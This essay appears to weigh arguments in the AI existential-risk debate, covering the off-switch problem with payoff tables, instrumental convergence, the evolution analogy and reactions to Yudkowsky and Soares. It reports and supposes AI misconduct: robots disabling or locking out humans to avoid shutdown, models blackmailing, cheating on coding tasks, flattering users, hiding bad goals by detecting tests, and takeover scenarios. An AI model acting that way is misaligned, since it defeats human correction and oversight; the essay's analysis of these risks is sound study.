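| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Leave alone |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Disable |
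| 0.60 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.00 | Leave alone |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so any penalty above 1 makes this robot safe, and LeCun is right that a single simple term is enough. Russell's mathematics is correct, but designers can address the problem it describes.

The penalty is harder to set when the example is less simple. If the robot's task is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 × *p*. With *p* at 0.01, a penalty of 2 no longer works, because disabling the human yields 998 and leaving the human alone yields 990. Designers have to set the penalty according to what the task is worth, which they may not know in advance.

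The penalty also has to cover every way of preventing a switch-off. A robot that locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch gets its full reward of 1 without disabling anyone. Designers can penalize that too, but if there are twenty ways to prevent a switch-off and they think of nineteen, the robot does best by using the twentieth. Zador's force field is one such way. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Russell made the general point that a system that optimizes some variables will often push variables outside its objective to extreme values, including variables that people care about.

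Zador's worry about retaliation can be added to the same calculation. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt to disable the human fails and ends the errand. The attempt then yields 1 − *q* − *c* and is worthwhile only if *q* + *c* is less than *p*. If *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.2, the robot leaves the human alone even without a penalty. Zador is right about weak robots, but this protection weakens as robots become more capable.

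Being able to change the objective doesn't solve the problem either. If a robot values only coffee, a person who might reprogram it to make tea is as much of an obstacle as one who might switch it off.

Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that the human will use the switch only when bringing the coffee would do harm worth −1, perhaps because the cup is about to spill on a child. Leaving the human alone still yields 1 − *p*. Disabling the human now yields (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, which is worse, so the robot has a reason to leave the human alone. This depends on the robot's trust in human judgment. If it believed that more than half of switch-offs were mistakes, disabling the human would be better again.

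Russell and LeCun agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether designers will cover the important routes, set the penalties high enough and notice their mistakes in time to correct them.

### LeCun and Mitchell since 2019

LeCun's remark that no AI was autonomous is out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that this and similar incidents did not worry him at all and were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

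This is consistent with what LeCun said in 2019. He blames poor engineering, not a drive for power, and he thinks people can fix it. But Russell could describe the incident in almost the same way, as a system pursuing the objective it had, with a result its designers did not intend and safeguards that failed. LeCun's earlier confidence also depended on designers being competent. He now tells Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more bad safeguards, at least for a while.

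LeCun would probably answer, as he did in the Facebook thread, that new technologies always involve mistakes. Early jetliners lost their wings, and engineers learned from it. The comparison depends on the first serious AI failures being small enough to learn from. Since he was talking to a reporter and not replying to Russell, the interview is better evidence of how his view has developed than of how he treats critics.

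Mitchell has questioned the other claim, orthogonality. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote her April 2024 interview with *El País*. She called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. The quoted passage does not address Bostrom's reply that a system can be skilled at planning without being morally motivated, but a few sentences in a newspaper are too little to judge her reasoning by.

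### Pinker and Scott Alexander

Pinker makes two arguments about machine goals that closely resemble LeCun's. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. He also writes that takeover scenarios rest on the mistaken assumption that intelligence implies a will to power, when the two just happen to go together in humans.

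The first argument is partly about words, because Pinker counts good sense about goals as part of intelligence and Bostrom does not. The second argument does not address instrumental convergence, which holds that the pursuit of power follows from having a goal, not from being intelligent. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* recalls that Russell explained this to Pinker in a podcast debate. If Pinker later repeated the argument about a will to power without responding to Russell, that would count as "not met", but the reprinted passage is undated and could be older than the debate.

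In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two options and reward clever put-downs. He apologized for any offense but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Refusing a public debate is not a failure to answer critics, and Levy's doubts about judging experts by their debating skill support the refusal.

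Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and answered the four arguments in Pinker's letter in order. Pinker's first argument was that proponents treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, when any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good argument for why this should stop just short of the human level. This reply addresses capability, but it doesn't show what a more intelligent machine would aim at.

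Seven weeks later Pinker published his long essay in *Quillette*. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans an impediment, and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker presents this as absurd. The scenario also illustrates instrumental convergence, because the AI doesn't hate people but kills them for being in the way.

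The literary scholar Hollis Robbins judged the exchange between Alexander and Pinker in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice. In this account, Alexander holds that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Pinker holds that a machine's dependence on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, but Alexander expects people to hand over control of the supply. If the satire is accurate, Pinker's argument resembles LeCun's fourth reply in addressing whether a machine could do without people rather than what goals it would have.

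Pinker and Alexander both meet the criterion of answering critics. Each published a long response to the other's arguments within weeks, and Pinker used a taunt from Alexander's letter as his first heading.

### Philosophers who examine the premises

LeCun and Pinker mostly deny that anyone would build a dangerous machine. Some philosophers instead ask whether the arguments for concern are valid.

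Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say in a 2022 paper that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass humans at everything requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for a narrower skill at finding means to an end. If the two claims are about different kinds of intelligence, they don't together imply a catastrophe. This is a careful version of Pinker's remark about artificial stupidity. A proponent can still reply that a machine might reflect on its goals and keep them.

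Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who take the danger seriously, accept in a reply to critics that Gallow's work is a problem for some traditional versions of the argument, at least for someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals. The coffee robot has one known goal, and staying on serves it. But in a simplified case where an agent's preference between staying on and being off is random, it would prefer to be off half the time. To predict self-preservation, a proponent therefore has to assume something about which goals are likely. David Thorstad raises related doubts about theorems meant to show that most goals lead an agent to seek power.

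Cappelen and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that developers may constantly replace AI systems with better ones and frustrate most of their goals. Under such conditions, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe. They ask how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With invented probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, this route would add 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, to the risk.

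Another critic, Rory Svarc, objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues say they sympathize with the general point, but argue that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence. They also say the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. Russell, by contrast, told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false".

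Some people close to the proponents have similar doubts. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) is a long critique posted on two forums where many proponents write. Arepo, who claims no expertise, argues that the concept may be too vague to have made any real predictions, yet forecasts of AI takeover still rely heavily on it. The post illustrates this vagueness by describing the thesis as the claim that what is optimal for an arbitrary agent is unlikely to leave humans in control, which is considerably stronger than Bostrom's claim about shared means.

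A layperson who knows skepticism only from newspapers will therefore underestimate it. Swoboda and colleagues similarly write that academics have developed the case for existential risk at length, while critics have mostly made theirs in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, with a few exceptions such as Müller and Cannon.

### Three popular counterarguments

Swoboda and colleagues tried to correct this by restating three popular skeptical arguments as premises and conclusions, and found all three insufficient. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so readers have some reason to check whether the team presented the skeptics' arguments in their strongest form.

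The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms that AI already causes. The paper finds little evidence for this. Investment in AI rose, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Politicians have not neglected present harms either. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that some trade-offs probably exist. The argument also has no bearing on machine goals, because talk of a danger can distract people even if the danger is real.

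According to the argument from human frailty, AI can cause a catastrophe only through human error or malice, so reducing those is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply with a dilemma. If "frailty" has its ordinary meaning, the premise may be false, because separate groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If it covers every decision that ever contributes to harm, the premise is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough, noting that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

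The third argument, the closest to LeCun's, is that people will pass several checkpoints at which they can stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's version is that people can deal with a doomsday computer by not building one. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after superintelligence exists are unpromising, because such a machine would probably find its own resources and could manipulate the people guarding the checkpoints.

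The reply that a superintelligence would get past every guard follows largely from the definition of the term. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which includes persuasion and planning. A skeptic can accept that such a machine would get past every guard and still think developers will probably build weaker systems first, and notice and correct their failures. Russell and LeCun were arguing about this when they discussed Facebook.

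### Reading a transcript

A written exchange is better evidence for the marker on answering critics than an interview or a lecture, because the objection and the reply appear side by side. Even a reader who doesn't know what a Markov decision process is can see in the 2019 thread that LeCun stated Russell's argument correctly before rejecting it.

In a comment thread, it is safer to grade people on what they wrote than on what they left out. Russell's silence about orangutans could mean that he had no answer, thought the point trivial, or never saw it. It can also be unclear who is replying to whom, and at one point LeCun could not tell whether Russell was answering him or Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread with typos corrected and formatting improved, and includes an offer to make changes at the request of anyone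 quoted, so the text is close to the original but not identical.

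## How risk proponents answer optimism drawn from current models

LeCun and Pinker argue mainly about what sensible engineers would build, but other skeptics argue from existing systems. Large language models seem to capture what people value, and they usually follow instructions, so these skeptics expect more capable versions to behave well too.

They also explain why the models behave well. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which scores the model's output and slightly adjusts all of its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score. Developers also learn from problems that appear in use. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, although nobody had found a general solution to alignment, the problem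 of giving AI the goals its developers intend.

Proponents accept most of these observations. They deny that the good behavior of a weak system reveals what a powerful one would want.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that a process can optimize hard for one thing and still create a mind that wants another, and he expects gradient descent to do the same. Natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, but it produced people who use contraception and love ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved.

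Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, thinks this compares the wrong things. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he divides every learning system into three levels.

| Level | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules for learning | Genome | Training code |
| Holds what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
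| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Evolution acts almost entirely on the top level. It does not pass on the skills and values that people acquire during their lives, so their children have to learn them from their surroundings. Gradient descent acts directly on the middle level.

On this account, people's taste for ice cream is much less worrying, because nobody alive today trained in the Stone Age. A modern child eats ice cream, enjoys it and wants more, which is ordinary learning from reward. It would be more worrying if the Stone Age were humanity's training and the modern world its deployment, because people trained to hunt gazelles would then have unexpectedly gone after ice cream instead. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, because developers often use reward functions that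 are themselves learned in training, and they don't know exactly what those functions reward.

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize make the same argument as Pope. A commenter on a forum copy of their piece replied that developers adjust a model's weights only through a simple score and a standard updating rule. The commenter added that both would easily fit into a genome, which also sets the rules by which a brain rewires itself. In the commenter's view, developers have fine control in principle, but in practice they choose a score more or less by feel and see what works.

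This answers the point about control, since access to every weight is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to change them. But it only partly defends the analogy, because developers also choose the training data and can include a huge number of examples of the behavior they want, which evolution had no way to do.

Barnett and colleagues think human upbringing is a better comparison. A person raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, replied that people raised to condemn extramarital sex often have it anyway. Both examples seem right. Upbringing predicts what people will say is wrong well, but it is less reliable at predicting what they will do when tempted, which is what proponents worry about.

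Pope (2023) applied his argument to the speed of progress in another essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI's abilities, like the leap human civilization made on an evolutionary timescale. Pope argued that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, because animals lose nearly everything they have learned when a generation dies. One critic said this misdescribed evolutionary history. Another objected that if people had to discard every historical comparison whose causes they understood, few would be left.

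Some proponents now put less weight on the analogy with evolution. Max Harms disagrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill's overall verdict on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, but agrees with him that the analogy has limited value, though it is informative in some ways.

### Yudkowsky's exchange with Pope

Pope was responding to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky first called the response "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He also wondered why anyone would answer an unscripted podcast for beginners instead of his more detailed writing, and he suggested choosing one item from his published list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope had done this seven months earlier, with the item on evolution, in a post that had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one drew in a day.

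Pope said his section on self-improvement was the strongest, but that he would be most interested in a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky replied to the section on self-improvement. In the podcast he had said that current AI doesn't get smarter as it runs, and Pope had objected that models improve throughout training. Yudkowsky called this a complete misunderstanding and said he had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone uses it.

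Pope acknowledged that he had not considered this reading and added the correction to his post. He then argued that the corrected claim was also wrong, because developers can already build systems that learn continuously and mostly choose not to. Another forum member later answered the post at length, and Yudkowsky reportedly called those answers "pretty decent".

Yudkowsky's reply partly meets the marker for answering critics. He asked for one point and answered it, which is reasonable for someone with so many critics. But he left others to answer the objection to the evolution analogy, which later became central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. Pope meets the marker for admitting errors. He printed the correction and added a note saying that he had overclaimed in a passage about whether people value being able to predict what they see.

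### Barnett on specifying human values

Before he co-founded Mechanize, Matthew Barnett asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) separates three things that people often confuse: whether an AI understands human values, whether it cares about them, and whether it provides a function that a person can use to learn how good or bad an outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values might not provide such a function, since it could lie or stay silent.

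Barnett argues that MIRI used to think it would be hard to obtain a function that recognizes bad outcomes. In an old essay, Yudkowsky describes a magical device that grants a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building, but harms her in the process. In a 2017 talk, Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron as instructed but floods the room, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. GPT-4 can tell a user that these outcomes are bad about as reliably as an ordinary person can. Barnett concludes that one part of the problem is easier than MIRI had suggested, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

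Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In May 2024 he also added a note to the old essay complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that AI could not understand human values. Neither statement addresses Barnett's argument, which is about the usable function. Barnett's essay now opens with a warning against this misreading of his argument, but he has edited the essay over time and may have added some of its warnings after Yudkowsky replied.

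Barnett and Yudkowsky came closer to the real disagreement in a discussion under the old essay. Barnett argued that developers could connect a good function to an AI, which would then only have to care about something simple. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect function might simplify some approaches, but said nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen target. He added that the function needs some physical form. If it is a person who presses a button to show approval, the AI can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett answered that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that people could use simpler tools to supervise the AI without losing control.

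Yudkowsky meets the marker for answering critics here, although his first replies missed the point. The historical question is less settled. Yudkowsky called it anachronistic to read later distinctions into a 2007 essay, while another forum member accepted Barnett's account of the history and said the community had changed its mind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early, and called this an update to some of their models.

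### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues went further in November 2025 and criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's whole method. Barnett's company aims to automate most work, which gives him and his colleagues a commercial reason to reject pessimism, although he had made similar criticisms before the company existed.

They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but effectively no research on real models. They ask that a theory about how training shapes goals predict something about today's systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing anyone can observe now would count against it, and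 they compare the method to theology.

S.K. answered the essay line by line. The essay complains that the book relies on vague theory and parables instead of evidence, and S.K. responded by summarizing the book's argument chapter by chapter in a few paragraphs. The essay also says that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no current model could take over or survive without people, so even an AI with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. This is a good answer, but it partly concedes the complaint about evidence, because if hostile and friendly AIs behave alike until one of them could win, observation cannot distinguish them before then.

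Some commenters on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' piece rejected the demand for data. One argued that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to object that nobody has seen them yet. Logic can show that a danger is possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, and a claim about likelihood needs some evidence about what training usually produces.

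Another commenter thought the essay had attacked the weakest version of the case. They argued that an AI could be dangerous without having alien goals, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. A third person replied that this might be a better argument but was not the one in the book.

The Mechanize founders receive "partly met" for describing opponents fairly. They quote Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length, including its explanation of why friendly chatbots prove little. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss the two as religious leaders, but the same section calls their work "more theology than science". S.K.'s replies don't count toward a grade for Yudkowsky and Soares, because S.K. does not speak for them.

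### Counting possible goals

The book argues, in part, that most goals that would make an AI act friendly now would turn out badly once it was powerful. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Someone could argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, and that the coworker may be planning to poison everyone, but they say nobody thinks this way without specific evidence.

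Counting possibilities is informative only if they are about equally likely. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible goals are dangerous, but training is 1,000 times as likely to produce the safe one as any particular dangerous one. The chance of a safe result is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 99), or about 91%. Pope gives a real case in which theory misled people about training: experts in statistical learning wrongly expected very large neural networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Pope and Nora Belrose have since argued more generally that counting goals is a poor guide to what training will produce.

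Yudkowsky's reply depends on a distinction between beliefs and preferences, which he calls central to his thinking. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong answers. It corrects a bad preference only if that preference changes the AI's behavior during training, and many different preferences may lead to the same behavior there. This explains how a dangerous goal could survive training but doesn't show that one usually will.

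### Endpoints and paths

Barnett had already accused MIRI of making unfalsifiable claims in a forum comment, where he reported Yudkowsky's defense that an endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it. Barnett called this a cop-out because long-range forecasts are usually less accurate than short-range ones.

Other commenters gave examples in Yudkowsky's favor. People can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A spectator who can't guess the next move of the chess program Stockfish can be sure that it will beat a human. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a quintillion.

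So the general claim is sometimes true. Barnett answered that chemists and physicists have strong evidence for their endpoints, and that the chess example assumes what it should prove. It assumes that AI and humanity are playing a game only one can win, that all the AIs are on one side, and that they want to win.

Another participant made what seems to me—

on balance—the most useful point in the discussion. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear on the way. The atom is similar, because the same theory predicts that half of a large sample will decay within the first minute. Someone with a good theory of an endpoint can't predict everything before it, but can usually predict something.

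In the podcast, Yudkowsky offered what he called a very unreliable wild guess, that an AI trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope replied that when a prompt tells models they can influence their future training data, they choose text that suits the role in the prompt, not simply the most predictable text. This is mild evidence against the guess, though Yudkowsky deserves some credit for making one that evidence could bear on.

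Daniel Kokotajlo defended MIRI differently, arguing that if pessimists and optimists predict the same events until it is too late, then neither theory is testable, and skeptics can't hold that against only one of them. He thought people should instead ask who makes specific predictions and offers bets. On this he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed forecasts.

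### What friendly behavior shows

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts at even odds between two theories. According to the optimistic theory, training gives models roughly the goals people want. According to the pessimistic theory, it gives them other goals, and they act friendly because training rewarded friendly acts. If friendly behavior has a probability of 0.99 under the optimistic theory, how far observing it should shift the reader's odds depends on its probability under the pessimistic theory.

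| Probability of friendly behavior if pessimists are right | Chance that optimists are right, after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 91% |

The first result, for example, is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95). Yudkowsky and Soares in effect defend this row when they write that developers trained the chatbot over and over until it said friendly things. If they are right, friendliness is very weak evidence. Millions of friendly conversations don't add much either, because the same training explains all of them.

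The correct row depends on what the pessimistic theory implied before anyone saw the result. If a pessimist in 2015 would have given friendly chatbots a probability of 0.50, the second row applies, and a pessimist who now says 0.95 is hiding a failed prediction. This is the most serious part of the Mechanize founders' complaint. A pessimist can reply that the theory was always about superintelligence and implied nothing about chatbots, but then chatbots' behavior, good or bad, is not evidence for or against the theory.

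The calculation also shows a weakness in the cookie example. A poisoner and a generous coworker would both bring cookies, so the cookies are almost no evidence of which one brought them. People trust the coworker because poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines, and the dispute is about whether dangerous ones would be rare.

### Blackmail, cheating and "human" behavior

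Yudkowsky and Soares do cite misbehaving chatbots. An online supplement to their book lists six cases, which Barnett and colleagues quote:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself;
- several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks;
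- Grok made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update;
- chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The supplement says these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AI nice were easy. The Mechanize founders reply that every case is distinctly human, since Hitler, for example, was a real person. They add that such behavior is rare.

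Suppose the probability that a model blackmails someone in a test is 0.8 if the alien theory is true, 0.2 if niceness is easy, and 0.7 if models have human drives. A reader who starts at even odds between the alien theory and easy niceness should move to 80% for the alien theory after seeing blackmail. If the alternative is human drives, the reader should move only to 53%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a good argument against companies that call niceness easy, but a poor one against the Mechanize founders.

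Cheating is even weaker evidence, because researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' article cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Nearly any theory of AI training now predicts this kind of behavior.

But a theory that models have human drives rules out very little unless its supporters say in advance what would count as alien, since people have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and committed genocide. By their own standard, the Mechanize founders should do so. S.K. proposes some candidates for alien behavior, including a persona of GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about them on Reddit. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, since aligning an AI with human drives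 might be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis.

The Grok case is harder for both sides. The founders say that strange reactions to hostile prompts show little about future superintelligent AIs, because they see no reason to expect such AIs to face inputs chosen to trip them up. S.K. replies that nobody was attacking Grok. An employee of its maker, xAI, had reportedly written an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. That is a fair reply to the point about hostile prompts, but if one instruction was enough to cause Grok's behavior, the behavior is doubtful evidence of a lasting drive.

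### One try or many

The two sides also disagree about whether developers can keep correcting such faults. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is able to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, and that the methods must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues object that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and say that AIs of similar power would reveal problems while people could still fix them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this description, since the damage was limited and people could study the attack.

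Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the objection with a story about unfriendly dragons that would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. The founders answer that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. S.K. points to *AI 2027*, where a company improves its AI step by step and doesn't notice that one version has acquired the wrong goals. This is also fiction, but it highlights the key assumption that faults will be visible at the intermediate stages.

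S.K. doubts this because the leading models can probably detect tests, so a model with bad goals could behave well until the test was over. That possibility weakens the evidence from bad results as well as clean ones. With the earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.2, a test without blackmail would lower the probability of the alien theory from 50% to 20%. If an alien AI would usually detect the test and behave well, leaving only a 0.3 probability of blackmail, a clean result would lower the theory's probability only to 47%, and blackmail would raise it to 60% instead of 80%. A proponent who dismisses clean tests for this reason also has to accept the lower figure for blackmail.

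## How predictions of near-certain extinction were received, 2022–2025

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Many other risk proponents consider that much too confident, and have said so. If they had kept quiet to protect a shared cause, skeptics would have good reason to distrust risk proponents in general.

### "Death with dignity" and after

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fools' joke. But Yudkowsky opened it by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard".

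Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people to maximize the log odds of humanity's survival, according to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a forum member's reply to him. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. The reply did not dispute his forecast, but objected that "dying with dignity" was a demotivating way to think about it.

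Yudkowsky could have used the date to disown the forecast later, but he repeated it in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 without presenting it as a joke. He described that piece as a poorly organized list of rants. In it, he wrote that he would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think the problem was impossible, and wrote that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the "first critical try", an argument that he and Soares repeated in their 2025 book.

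In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky responded in *Time* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), writing that a pause would be better than nothing but that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He wrote that if policymakers carried on as usual, their own children would die.

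Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, argued about the proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* under a copy posted on a forum. One commenter thought it made a lot of sense, and another objected that it went well beyond ordinary treaties. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky was asking for policies that might include a strike on a rogue data center, not for an immediate strike, and the commenter who had blurred that distinction edited their comment.

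### Christiano's list

The most thorough challenge to *AGI Ruin* came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano agrees that there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

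Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters. His first disagreement is with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. This is a little harsh, because *AGI Ruin* acknowledges that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But Yudkowsky also argued there that many problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its operators, will not appear naturally until AI is dangerous. Christiano replied that researchers can study that kind of deception in advance.

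Christiano also points out that hopes can be disjunctive, meaning that only one has to come true. Suppose there are ten approaches to alignment, each with a 5% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten would succeed or fail together, it stays at 5%. Someone who is nearly certain of failure therefore has to show that the approaches share a flaw, not just that each one has a fault. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, but Christiano regards one small group's failure as weak evidence that the idea is unworkable.

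Christiano concludes overall that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating an opposing view so well that its supporters would take him for one of their own. But Christiano admits that he states most of the disagreements on his list without argument, so on those points a layperson has only one expert's word against another's.

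When a commenter under the list said they had written a similar one privately, Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private and urged people who disagreed to speak up. Some replied bluntly that newcomers feared for their reputations, and several people blamed his condescension. Open disagreement was evidently easier for someone with Christiano's standing.

*Success without dignity* said its author had heard no "knockdown arguments for doom" and placed the burden of proof on the pessimists. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questioned how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's estimates. After a long discussion, its author added a list of the post's mistakes and said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

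### The book's argument and its odds

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They begin by arguing that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Nobody designs these systems part by part, so developers can't simply write good values into them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with strange preferences that nobody chose.

They then argue that a superintelligence would get what it wanted. They compare people facing one to the Aztecs facing guns, and tell a story, which they stress is only one possibility, in which an AI releases a mild virus that later causes cancers, so that people turn to the AI for a cure. In their view, the AI would not need to hate anyone, because a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to satisfy strange preferences. They think an AI would be as unlikely to create such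 a world by chance as people would be to build every house from a prime number of stones.

They argue that humanity gets only one attempt, and conclude that nobody should make it. They want international monitoring of any cluster with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and treaties backed by the threat of force. They compare companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung kills everyone and nobody knows which one it is.

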